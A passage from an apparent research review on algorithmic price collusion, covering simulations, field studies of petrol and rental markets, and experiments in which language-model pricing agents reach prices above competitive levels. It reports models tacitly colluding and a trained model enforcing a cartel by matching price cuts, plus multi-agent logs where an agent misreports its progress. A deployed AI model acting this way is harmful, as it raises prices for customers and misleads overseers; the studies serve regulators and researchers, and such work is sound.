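The learning method, the initial estimates and the amount of exploration are properties of the agents, while the number of sellers, the level of random trading and any legal restriction on algorithms are part of the structure. Simulations make it easy to change either, and several of these studies changed both.

Adding sellers reduces overcharging, but how much depends on what causes it. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the profit gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. It also fell below 60% when an extra seller kept entering and leaving at random. Asker and colleagues' short-sighted programs showed little tendency to overcharge once there were five of them. Abada and Lambin found that a regulator could improve the outcome by requiring the programs to learn separately or by intervening while they learned.

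The table below shows the results for the two cells in which only one thing changes. The fourth cell, in which both change, adds little when one change alone already makes prices competitive.

| Market | Harm as it happened | Agents changed, rules kept | Agents kept, rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues, patient sellers | 85% profit gain | About 20% with a new partner, then mostly restored | 56% with four sellers |
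| Abada and Lambin, batteries | Seemingly collusive decisions | Some better programs exploit programs of this kind | Regulator can improve the outcome |
| Asker and colleagues, short-sighted sellers | Prices far above cost | Competitive if both learn from prices not charged | Little overcharging with five sellers |
| Banchio and Mantegazza | Recurring phases of high prices | Competitive if both explore more | — |
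| Arunachaleswaran and colleagues | 74% of monopoly price | Competitive with two no-swap-regret learners | Still high under a ban on threats |
| Wu and Zeevi, oblivious sellers | Anywhere from competitive to collusive | Competitive if one is informed | Same conclusion with more sellers |
| Tran and Yu, trading | 86% of the way to a cartel | Bias disappears if both learn from orders not placed | Weak retaliation with less random trading |

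For Asker and colleagues, Banchio and Mantegazza, and Tran and Yu, the entry in the third column comes from changing both programs at once, so it is easy to overstate what either one did. A learning bias raises prices in these markets because both sellers have it, and a biased seller facing a better program would mostly harm itself. The two sellers cause the high prices together, and it would be misleading to say that either causes them alone. In Calvano and colleagues' market, forcing one seller to cut its price can at least reveal a retaliating strategy in each program. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' market has no such strategy, so a regulator who banned threats would leave the price at 74% of the monopoly level.

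## Pricing software in real markets: German petrol stations and online shops

In a simulation, the economist writes both the programs and the market's rules. Researchers who study real markets usually don't know which sellers use pricing software, and they can't order a seller to stop using it. They have to look for places where some sellers adopted software and others didn't.

### Finding the adopters

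*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies German petrol stations, where pricing software based on machine learning became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, partly because regulators feared tacit collusion. Websites and apps show these prices to drivers. The same data give researchers a detailed price record and allow pricing programs to track competitors' prices.

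No public list shows which stations use pricing software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe four markers: how often a station changes its price each day, how fast it reacts to rivals, and how strongly its prices respond to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each station and marker, the researchers found the week when behaviour before and after differed most. A single marker can change for many reasons, such as a new manager, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two markers changed within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

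Comparing these stations with the rest would still be misleading, because stations chose whether to adopt. If they tend to buy software when their margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) are already under pressure, for example, the comparison will understate its effect. The researchers therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that makes adoption more likely but has no other connection to the station's margin. Their instrument was the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. When headquarters subsidises software, stations adopt it for reasons unrelated to their own neighbourhood. The researchers estimated that adoption raised a station's margin by about 15% on average. The method would fail if headquarters simultaneously changed something else that affects margins, such as its general pricing policy.

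### No adopters, one adopter, all adopters

Adopting the software did not raise margins at stations without local rivals. This suggests that it raised margins elsewhere by weakening competition, since other benefits, such as better demand predictions, should have helped stations without rivals too. The result also partly addresses the concern about headquarters, because a general decision to charge more should have raised margins at these stations as well.

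In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted pricing software. Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40%, compared with markets where no station had adopted it. In a 2024 webinar for MSI, a marketing research institute, Ershov put it at 30%, so the size of the increase is less certain than the pattern.

For two stations, this comparison estimates an interaction term directly. With margins measured relative to a market with no adopters, the term is the effect of both adopting, minus the effect of each adopting alone:

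$$d(\{1,2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) \approx 40 - 0 - 0 = 40$$

The whole increase is joint, which the Shapley values of 20 points for each station would conceal.

However, this comparison is between different towns, not repeated runs of the same town. The researchers also found no clear change with one adopter, which doesn't mean the effect was exactly zero. If a lone adopter raised margins by 3%, for example, the interaction term would be 34 points instead of 40, which would hardly alter the conclusion.

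### How the programs kept margins up

The price record contains a clue about the mechanism. Where all stations had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Clark and Ershov call this "somewhat analogous" to a strategy of punishing price cuts. Part of the finding follows from the method, since faster reactions to rivals were one of the four markers used to identify adopters. The difference between responses to cuts and rises is more informative because it doesn't follow from the method.

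Even so, matching a price cut isn't necessarily punishment, as Tran and Yu's baseline showed. The researchers in Germany also couldn't make stations cut their prices, so they saw only the cuts that stations chose to make.

The 2021 working version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, which used three markers instead of four, found that margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. It interpreted the delay as a sign that the programs were learning not to undercut each other. If so, they learned far faster than the simulated programs. A station that changes its price ten times a day makes fewer than 4,000 changes in a year, whereas Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. Commercial software starts with historical data, which may explain some of the difference.

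Nobody outside the industry knows which program each station used. Harrington (2024), an economist who studies collusion, writes that stations in Germany widely adopted the software of one supplier, a2i Systems. Rival stations may therefore often have run the same program, but the study can't establish whether margins rose more where rivals shared one. Clark and Ershov therefore want competition authorities to carry out a census of petrol-pricing software. A regulator could require rivals to use different suppliers if the increase comes from sharing one, but that rule would achieve nothing if any two programs produce the increase.

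Since April 2026, Germany has allowed all petrol stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon. Radio Hamburg, in *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel*, reports that the federal cartel office has recorded many violations. According to *12-Uhr-Regel*, an article in the trade magazine Autohaus, the government's first evaluation found steadier prices over the day, but probably not lower ones. This is only a rough rule-change test of the software's effect, because stations can still match each other's cuts at any hour, which is the behaviour Assad and colleagues found suspicious. The rule may even discourage cuts, because a station that lowers its price in the afternoon can't raise it again until the next day.

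### When the supplier is known

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, could identify the software supplier. They studied American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019 and used industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to work out which management companies used which software. RealPage's YieldStar, now the subject of lawsuits, and its rival LRO dominated the market until late 2017, with similar shares.

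Pricing software can help landlords follow the market, or it can recommend the rents that maximise its users' combined profit. During the recession of 2008–2010, landlords who used the software charged less than landlords of similar buildings without it and had fewer empty flats. In the recovery they charged more and had more empty flats. The lower rents in the recession are good evidence that the software helped landlords follow the market, since coordinated landlords would have no reason to charge less than everyone else.

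To look for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods. If the software only helps landlords follow the market, then as more buildings adopt it, users' rents and occupancy should rise or fall together. If users are in effect pricing jointly, rents should rise and occupancy fall. They found the second pattern where more neighbouring buildings used the same product. The share of neighbouring buildings using the other product had no significant effect.

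Rising costs across a neighbourhood could produce the same pattern, so they also estimated a model of how renters choose between buildings. They then tested whether the observed rents fitted better with each landlord maximising its own profit or with users of the same software maximising their joint profit. For both products, the assumption of joint profit maximisation fitted better before RealPage bought LRO in 2017. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products. The estimated difference in 2019 was $25 a month per flat on average.

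This is probably the best field evidence that a shared supplier matters, at least for rents. It depends on the demand model being roughly right, and Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the programs, so they can't say how the coordination came about. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) also raises the possibility that pooling landlords' data could change rents even if every landlord still acted alone.

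A shared program also makes the replacement test ambiguous. If an investigator replaces the program in one building, the neighbouring buildings still price jointly, but the coordination disappears if it is replaced in all of them. To apply the test, the investigator has to decide whether a program used in a hundred buildings counts as one agent or a hundred.

### Online shops that reprice at different speeds

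Prices can also rise without a shared program or any learning. According to *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), programs that follow simple fixed rules remain far more common in online retail than programs that learn. Brown and MacKay (2023) argue in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that even simple rules can raise prices if some sellers can react faster than others.

MacKay and Brown collected prices for allergy drugs at five large American online retailers. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, they explain that some retailers updated prices weekly, some daily and some within an hour. The faster retailers reacted to the slower ones' price changes and charged substantially less.

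A small example shows how the difference in speed can raise both sellers' prices. Two shops sell similar products that, for simplicity, cost them nothing. Each shop's daily sales are 42, minus 3 times its own price, plus 2 times its rival's. If both set prices once a week at the same moment, each does best by charging £10.50 and earns about £331 a day. Then one shop buys software that resets its price within the hour.

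1. Whatever the slow shop charges, the fast shop's program chooses the most profitable reply, which in this market is £7 plus a third of the slow shop's price.
2. The slow shop can no longer treat its rival's price as fixed. If it cuts its own price by £3, the rival's falls by £1, and if it raises its price by £3, the rival's rises by £1.
3. A price cut therefore wins the slow shop fewer customers than before, and a price rise loses it fewer. Its best price goes up to £12, and the fast shop replies with £11.

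At these prices, the slow shop sells 28 units a day and earns £336. If the fast shop's price stayed at £11, the slow shop could cut its price to £10.67, sell 32 units and earn £341. But the fast shop's program would cut its price to £10.56 within the hour, leaving the slow shop with about 31 sales and £332, so the slow shop doesn't cut.

The fast shop now earns £363. Both shops earn more than when they moved together, and customers pay more at both. The slow shop has no reason to buy the same software, because if both moved at the same speed again, the price would return to £10.50 and the slow shop would earn less.

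Neither shop misbehaves. The fast shop replies with its most profitable price at that moment, and would do the same if the market were closing tomorrow. Replacing either shop with another profit-seeking shop of the same speed leaves prices at £12 and £11, while making both set prices at the same time returns both prices to £10.50. The harm is therefore structural, although one shop paid for the speed that causes it. Someone who compared only the price lists would probably suspect the slow shop, which charges more, and praise the fast one for competing.

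The example also shows how a forced price cut can mislead an investigator. The fast shop would respond, and the cut would lose money, as in Calvano and colleagues' market. But the response would be only a third as large as the cut, which is within Tran and Yu's range for sellers who ignore the future.

Brown and MacKay have only indirect evidence that this happens in practice. Their model predicts that retailers that update prices faster will charge less, and they do, but lower costs could also explain their lower prices. Nobody has observed the same five retailers all updating prices at the same speed, so any estimate of how much customers overpay depends on the model.

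The German results also fit this mechanism poorly. The difference in speed should be greatest when only one of two stations has software, yet margins didn't rise in those markets. One possible reason is that stations without the software already changed prices several times a day, so the difference in speed was small.

### Repricing tools on Amazon

On Amazon, the effect of repricing tools depends on which rule they follow. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, the economist Leon Musolff finds that sellers who start using them lower their prices by 17%, and that market prices fall by 10%. Software companies responded by developing "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that rivals will follow. If a rival's program always charges a penny less than the cheapest competitor, a jump from £10 to £20 takes that program up to £19.99, and the two can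 start undercutting each other again. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, a resetting strategy eventually raised prices by 11.4%. Either replacing the resetting program with an ordinary undercutting one or replacing the rivals that follow automatically with ones that keep their prices low should prevent this. Musolff found that these price cycles were still rare, but his model suggests that they could become much more common and that the average price over a cycle would be the monopoly price.

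### Newer evidence that complicates the picture

*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) also links algorithms to both higher and lower prices. Greater use of algorithms goes with higher prices in markets where customers can easily search for alternatives, and with lower prices where searching is hard. The researchers attribute this to programs that collude on advertising as well as on prices, since sellers who spend less on advertising can afford to charge less. But they inferred which sellers used algorithms from how closely their prices tracked competitors' prices, and prices can also move together because sellers share the same costs.

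People may also refuse to leave prices to a program. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could choose whether to use a pricing algorithm that colludes when it plays against a copy of itself. When participants handed over their pricing completely, prices were higher at first but fell in later games. Participants undercut the algorithm's prices and, where they could, overrode its decisions, which made adopting it less attractive to others. The researchers found only limited evidence that the algorithm encouraged collusion. Petrol stations may be different, because the software's developers told Clark and Ershov's team, or at least their own customers, that most adopters let it run without human intervention.

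## Language models as competing sellers

A shop can now automate its prices by giving a language model a paragraph of instructions and a record of past sales. The model doesn't first have to practise for hundreds of thousands of rounds, as the Q-learning sellers did, which removes one of the main objections to the simulated results. Experimenters also have more to vary, because each seller now consists of a model that a supplier trained and an instruction that the shop's owner wrote. They can change the model, the instruction or the market while keeping the other two fixed.

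### The same model under two instructions

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) used Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market, where competing sellers would charge about 1.47 and a monopolist about 1.93. GPT-4 set the price for each seller separately, and the two sellers could not exchange messages. In each of 300 rounds, the model received its cost, a price ceiling, its own notes from the previous round, and a record of up to 100 past rounds showing both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. It received no information about how demand worked or that its rival was also a program.

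Both instructions told the model to seek the highest long-run profit and explore many strategies. The first, the "profit wording", also said that the model should "not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the "undercutting wording", mentioned risky or aggressive options and said that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales.

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each wording, and both led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting wording, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, and profits were 55% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. With the profit wording, prices were significantly higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and total profits came close to a monopolist's.

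Asker and colleagues found that telling a program how demand responds to price can lead to much lower prices, but this doesn't explain the difference here. When Fish and colleagues asked the model under the profit wording whether lower prices increase sales, it consistently answered that they do. The undercutting wording seems to have made the model more likely to act on information it already had.

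To test one possible reason, they returned to early rounds of the finished runs, replaced the model's notes with a single sentence, and had the model set the price again. Sentences about avoiding price wars raised the price by 0.039 on average, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small compared with a monopolist's markup over cost, which would be about 0.92, but each came from one sentence in one round.

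An owner would struggle to predict such effects. Fish and colleagues also told the model to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make future retaliation less of a deterrent. The average price stayed at 1.69, and the model's notes mentioned price wars more often. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann ran a similar market in English and Portuguese and found that the language affected the outcome.

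None of these owners asked for collusion. An owner who worried about it might even have asked the model. When Fish and colleagues did so, ChatGPT replied that it would not help them collude.

### Model, instruction or market

Giving the two sellers different instructions is a replacement test that changes an agent's instruction but not its model. When one GPT-4 seller had the profit wording and the other had the undercutting wording, both still charged more than the competitive price. The seller with the profit wording charged more and earned less than its rival, but it charged less than it would have against a seller with the same wording. Changing one owner's instruction therefore reduced the overcharge without removing it.

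The result also depends on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting wording, GPT-4 had charged 1.69, which is above the competitive price, but DeepSeek's average price was below it.

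In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) changed the market instead by adding a third seller. The profit gain fell from 98% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 56% to 27% for GPT-5.

The overcharge results from a combination of the model, the instruction and the market. Someone who had studied only DeepSeek could reasonably blame the profit wording, because the overcharge disappears without it. With GPT-4, the same change of wording leaves about half of the overcharge, so the owner who wrote the instruction has a better case for blaming the model's supplier or the market.

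### Mixing models from different suppliers

In most of these experiments, every seller uses the same model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) comes closer to a real replacement test, with four sellers and four models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each was its supplier's cheapest model, with reasoning set to the minimum. The experiment uses Calvano and colleagues' demand formula, but with four sellers the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. All sellers received a shortened version of the profit wording.

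Lee tried eleven mixes, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds. The final column, calculated from Lee's figures for consumer surplus, gives customers' loss compared with competition as a percentage of their loss under monopoly.

| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Customers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 119% |
| 4 Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 79% |
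| 4 DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 24% |
| 4 GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 111% |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 101% |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 68% |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 31% |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 85% |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 15% |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 9% |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 6% |

Replacing two of four DeepSeek sellers with Gemini raises the profit gain from 24% (95% interval 3–45%) to 73% (59–85%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Replacing the same two sellers with Claude raises it only to 33%, although a market of four Claude sellers reaches 79%. Results from single-model markets would not have been enough to predict these effects.

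The direction of the swap also matters. If the investigator starts with four Gemini sellers and replaces two with DeepSeek, the profit gain hardly changes, so the two replaced sellers seem not to be responsible. Replacing all four lowers the gain to 24%. The harm looks overdetermined when measured by profit, because two Gemini sellers are enough to produce it. It doesn't look overdetermined when measured by customers' losses, which fall from 119% to 68% when two sellers are replaced and to 24% when all four are.

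The two measures differ because in 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller stayed at 3.00, the price they had all opened with. Each earned less than half of the competitive profit, and in their notes they called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. The GPT sellers were a more extreme case, following one another's price movements without ever settling. In 14 of 20 runs they drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and so many customers left that the sellers earned less than they would have under competition. A regulator looking for collusive profits would find none here, although customers were worse off than they would have been under a cartel.

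GPT also made the other models' prices less stable. Only 11 of the 100 runs with at least one GPT seller reached stable prices, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without one.

Lee swaps sellers in pairs, so the results don't show what any single seller contributed. Differences between models are also better established than the effect of diversity. Lee compared each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the models it contained. After Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, only the market with one of each model differed significantly, and only on one of the two tests.

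### The seller that leads and the seller that profits

Gemini, which Lee describes as a price leader, started with high prices rather than raising them from a competitive level. It opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. DeepSeek's opening price averaged 2.74 and GPT's 1.87. Prices in markets with Gemini or Claude therefore fell at first, and the outcome depended on where they stopped. Gemini sellers changed their price in half of the first 30 rounds, but in only 8% of later ones. In those later rounds, a Gemini seller undercut by a rival lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time.

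Lee attributes the high prices in markets with Gemini to Gemini opening at a high price and soon ceasing to lower it. The opening price can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek opened higher than Claude on average and still ended far lower in markets where every seller was DeepSeek. A direct test would be to make Gemini open at 2.50 and change nothing else.

In the markets that Gemini and DeepSeek shared, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. This small price difference led to a profit gain of 87% for the DeepSeek sellers and 59% for the Gemini sellers. DeepSeek earned more in 14 runs and less in one, and the two tied in five. Across all the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. When all four competed, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

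Lee concludes that holding the leader liable would penalize the firm that gained least, while holding the biggest winner liable would penalize a firm that never raised its price. Gemini, the leader, did earn less than DeepSeek, but it earned much more than the sellers in an all-DeepSeek market did, so it was not a victim of the collusion.

The replacement test still identifies Gemini as a cause, because profits fall sharply when DeepSeek replaces it. However, a high price harms customers only if rivals don't undercut it by much. At the average prices above, a DeepSeek seller could have earned about 30% more in a single round by cutting its price to 1.51, if no one had reacted. The harm therefore depended on both the leader stopping at 1.85 and the follower stopping six cents below that. If the reference agent is a seller that takes every profitable price cut, the replacement test also identifies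 DeepSeek as a cause.

Neither fact establishes wrongdoing. A seller that posts a high price risks losing its customers, and a seller that slightly undercuts it is doing part of what competition requires. The profits are better evidence of who could repay customers than of who was at fault. Lee's sellers were told only to maximise long-run profit. An owner who chose Gemini after noticing that rivals follow its high prices, or who chose DeepSeek to profit from a rival's Gemini, would be easier to blame than any of them.

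### Whether anyone would punish a price cut

Fish and colleagues suspected that retaliation kept GPT-4's prices up. When a rival changed its price by one unit, a seller's next price tended to move in the same direction by about 0.10 under the profit wording, but by only 0.02 under the undercutting wording. The researchers considered this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

Tran and Yu found the same kind of pattern, with a value of 0.21, in sellers run by the open model gpt-oss-20b and told to consider only the current round's profit. Such a seller has no reason to punish anyone, so Tran and Yu forced price cuts in copies of the market, as they did with the Q-learning sellers.

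Of the nine language-model sellers tested without further training or an instruction to punish, only GPT-5.2 responded to a price cut like an enforcer. It matched a 10% cut almost exactly, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have cut its price by about a third as much. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and the test couldn't determine whether the original cut would have been profitable.

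Tran and Yu also multiplied every amount of money by ten, which should not change how a seller prices relative to cost. It changed the results for six of the seven open-model sellers they tested with their own instruction. On a scale where 0% is the competitive price and 100% is the monopoly price, Qwen3-8B's price fell from 186% to 98%. A seller that responds to the units in its prompt is following a habit with numbers, and a more careful model could probably earn more by undercutting it.

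Training can produce either habits or enforcement, and the price record doesn't show which. Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against either a scripted rival that copied its last price or one that repeatedly undercut it. They then paired each trained seller with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit.

When Tran and Yu forced a 10% price cut, the sellers trained against the copying rival didn't respond, and the cut earned an extra 39% of one round's competitive profit. These sellers had learned not to start a price war but hadn't learned to respond to one. The sellers trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full, and the cut lost 18%. This second pair was enforcing a cartel that nobody had trained it to form, because matching a rival's price cut had been profitable during training. The enforcement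 appeared in only four of nine training runs, and small cuts were still profitable.

The harm might last longer in the second pair, because an owner there would lose money by cutting its price, while an owner in the first pair could earn more by doing so. Lee and Park compared what nine models wrote with the prices they set, and concluded that a model's written reasoning is not enough to establish collusion.

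### The same models under new rules

*Institutional AI* reports a rule-change test in a *Cournot market*, where sellers choose quantities and the price falls as the total quantity rises. Two sellers offer the same two products, and each can make one of them more cheaply. They can collude by specialising, so that each has one product largely to itself.

GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played this game in same-model and mixed pairs, under three sets of rules:

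1. With no rules, the sellers simply maximised profit.
2. With a written ban, their prompts also contained a fixed text forbidding collusion and market division.
3. With enforced rules, a public document set out warnings, fines, suspensions and ways to return to good standing. Software looked for signs of market division in the public record and applied the penalties, but never altered a seller's quantities.

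Each condition had 90 runs. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4, according to how far the sellers specialised and how concentrated each product's market became, compared with the competitive outcome. Enforced rules lowered the average score from 3.1 to 1.8 and the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%. The written ban had no reliable effect.

The researchers explain the result with a simple condition. If p is the probability that collusion triggers a penalty, S the expected size of that penalty and Δπ the extra profit from colluding, then deterrence works when

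$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

If market division earns an extra 100 and the authorities catch it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to be at least 400 to offset the gain. A ban without enforcement leaves the penalty at zero. This condition assumes only that sellers respond to profit, which makes it attractive when nobody can inspect what a model has learned.

This is good evidence that the rules mattered, since the models were the same throughout. It is weaker evidence that customers benefited, because the enforcement software looked for the same kind of specialisation that the score measures, and sellers could have learned to avoid that pattern while still restricting output. The average score of 1.8 is also close to the level the researchers call moderate collusion.

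Garra tested three other changes in the DeepSeek price market. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second deducted expected damages from a seller's profit if prices stayed above the competitive level. The sellers saw only their reduced profits, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had recognised the penalty. The third was an extra seller that charged random prices around the old competitive level. Garra ran each version with both wordings, so the results fill all four cells of the two tests. The results are average prices, expressed as a percentage of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. Both benchmarks are adjusted when there is an extra seller.

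| Rule | Profit wording | Undercutting wording |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 57% | −17% |
| Warning | 24% | −4% |
| Hidden damages | 8% | −9% |
| Extra random seller | −37% | −57% |

Either a new instruction or the hidden damages removes nearly all of the overcharge in the top-left cell of the table. As in the bookshop spiral, the harm required both the agent and the structure. Each figure is an average of only seven runs, so the order of the remedies is less certain than it appears in the table. The extra seller also adds ordinary competition, which would lower prices even if the original two had never coordinated.

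The warning helped in Garra's market, while the written ban in the Cournot market did not. But the two experiments used different models, markets and texts, and the Cournot experiment had far more runs. It may be better to compare the ban with the undercutting wording, which lowered prices for both GPT-4 and DeepSeek. That wording suggests something to try, while a model under a ban has no reason to change its pricing unless it classifies that pricing as collusion.

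### Newer models

Fish and colleagues collected their main results in late 2023 and early 2024. In February 2026 they repeated the profit-wording experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and profits were 43% of the way. The overcharge had therefore persisted after two years of model improvements, though GPT-4's profits had been closer to the monopoly level. They did not compare the two wordings on GPT-5.2. Garra's experiment confirms the direction of the wording's effect on another model, but with lower prices.

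Tran and Yu used the same instruction with GPT-5.2, but their results are less striking. Average profit was 14% above the competitive level, compared with 22% in Fish and colleagues' runs, and the 14% was not significantly different from zero. Tran and Yu ran only eight sessions, and prices in two were still falling at round 100, so the two sets of results may not conflict. The open gpt-oss models priced near the competitive level under this instruction. GPT-5.5, which Tran and Yu tested only in their trading market, behaved almost exactly as a competitive trader would.

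The finding that some language models reach high prices without any instruction to collude has held up, but it doesn't extend to language models in general. In Lee and Park's two-seller markets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned nearly the full monopoly profit, while most of the smaller open models earned less than competitive sellers would. Lee also found large differences among four inexpensive models available in September 2026. A finding about one model is therefore poor evidence about its successor, and a supplier could change a market's prices by updating a model, even if no seller changes its instructions.

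## Finding the agent at fault in a team of language models

Developers often divide a task among several language models. For example, one plans the work, another searches the web, and a third writes code. When the team gets the answer wrong, its developers want to know which agent to fix. This should be easier than finding the agent at fault in a market, because the agents share a goal and an owner, nobody disputes that the answer is wrong, a log records every message, and the developers can run the team again with one agent changed. If investigators often blame the wrong agent even under these conditions, they are unlikely to do better in a market.

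### Looking for the decisive error

The best-known test of such investigations is Who&When, a benchmark from 2025. According to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs from two team frameworks, CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, whose agents ran on GPT-4o. Several people read each log independently, then discussed their disagreements until they settled on the *decisive error*, the earliest step at which a correct action would have led the team to succeed. This definition is a but-for test whose reference agent acts correctly at one step. But the labelers did not rerun the tasks to check that a correct action would have helped.

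A language model then acts as a judge. It reads the log and names the responsible agent and step. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DoVer* that the leading models of the time found the labelled step in less than 10% of cases. The prompt caused some of these errors. When the researchers numbered the steps and reminded GPT-4o of the labellers' instructions, its accuracy on the runs by hand-designed teams rose from 6% to 24%.

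Finding the agent at fault is easier than finding the step, mainly because there are few candidates. *DeFA* (2026) reports results for a simple method in which a judge model goes through the log step by step. With three models as the judge, the method found the right agent in 41–47% of cases and the right step in 22–27%. *POIROT* (2026) gives the team sizes for 121 of the cases: 23 have two agents, 89 have three and 9 have four. A random guess would be right about 36% of the time in those cases, so 41–47% is not impressive. The judges came within three steps of the labelled step about 60% of the time. That helps a developer who is going to read the log anyway, but it is not enough for assigning blame, because neighbouring steps often belong to different agents.

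Newer methods do better. *AgenTracer* trains a small model to trace failures that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows errors as they spread from step to step, and reports the best step accuracy of the methods it compares. Step accuracy remains well below agent accuracy for all of these methods.

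### Failures made to order

Researchers can get more reliable labels by causing the failures deliberately. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replayed successful runs up to some step, injected an error there and let the system continue. They collected 12,326 failed runs this way. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept an injected error only if it turned a success into a failure. Each error they kept is therefore a known but-for cause of the failure, and the reference agent is the same agent without that error.

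Judges get higher scores on these runs, but the scores are hard to interpret. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 on 311 runs of a text-game agent, each 30 steps long. The models found the faulty step in 56–59% of runs, while a simple word classifier found it in all of them. The classifier scored each step separately, so it couldn't have noticed, for example, that an agent claimed to have found a book it had failed to find in an earlier step.

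The injection also left a cruder clue: in these runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error. Picking the last step with any reasoning was therefore correct 99.7% of the time. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on the labels had learned this pattern, which came from how the benchmark was made. They scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. The untrained judges lost at most 9 points.

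Methods rank differently on injected errors and natural failures. On AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both, GPT-4.1 and a word classifier that sees one turn at a time each score 50.3%. The classifier scores 65.7% on the 108 injected errors, against 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but only 20.0% on the 55 natural failures, where GPT-4.1 scores 54.5%. The results on natural failures matter more, even though the sample is small, because an investigator will mostly face failures of that kind.

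Judges do much worse when several agents may be at fault. In Aegis, where the judge must name every faulty agent, GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7% of 600 conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent. But on a common measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% and blaming every agent scored 49.2%, so a benchmark that reported only this measure would barely distinguish the two.

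Injecting errors also decides in advance that an agent, rather than the structure, was at fault. Every failure in Who&When Pro has a faulty step because the researchers put one there. A judge could score 100% on it and still wrongly blame an agent in other failures that came from the way the team was organised.

### Failures with more than one explanation

Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the original Who&When cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the team had given up on one plan and started another, sometimes several times, and each attempt could contain its own decisive error. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. Some cases had more than one problem. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones, so its low overall score may be due as much to the labels as to the model.

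In five of the uncertain cases, the problem was poor coordination between agents. In one, the *orchestrator*, the agent that plans the work and instructs the others, told the browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent didn't report this and clicked on something unrelated instead. The attempt might have succeeded if the orchestrator had given a correct instruction, or if the browsing agent had reported the problem. As with the two bookshops, blaming only one agent leaves out the other's part in the failure.

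Experts disagree even more when they aren't asked to settle on one answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experienced AI engineers mark every step in 289 logs that they thought had caused a failure, and write down what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

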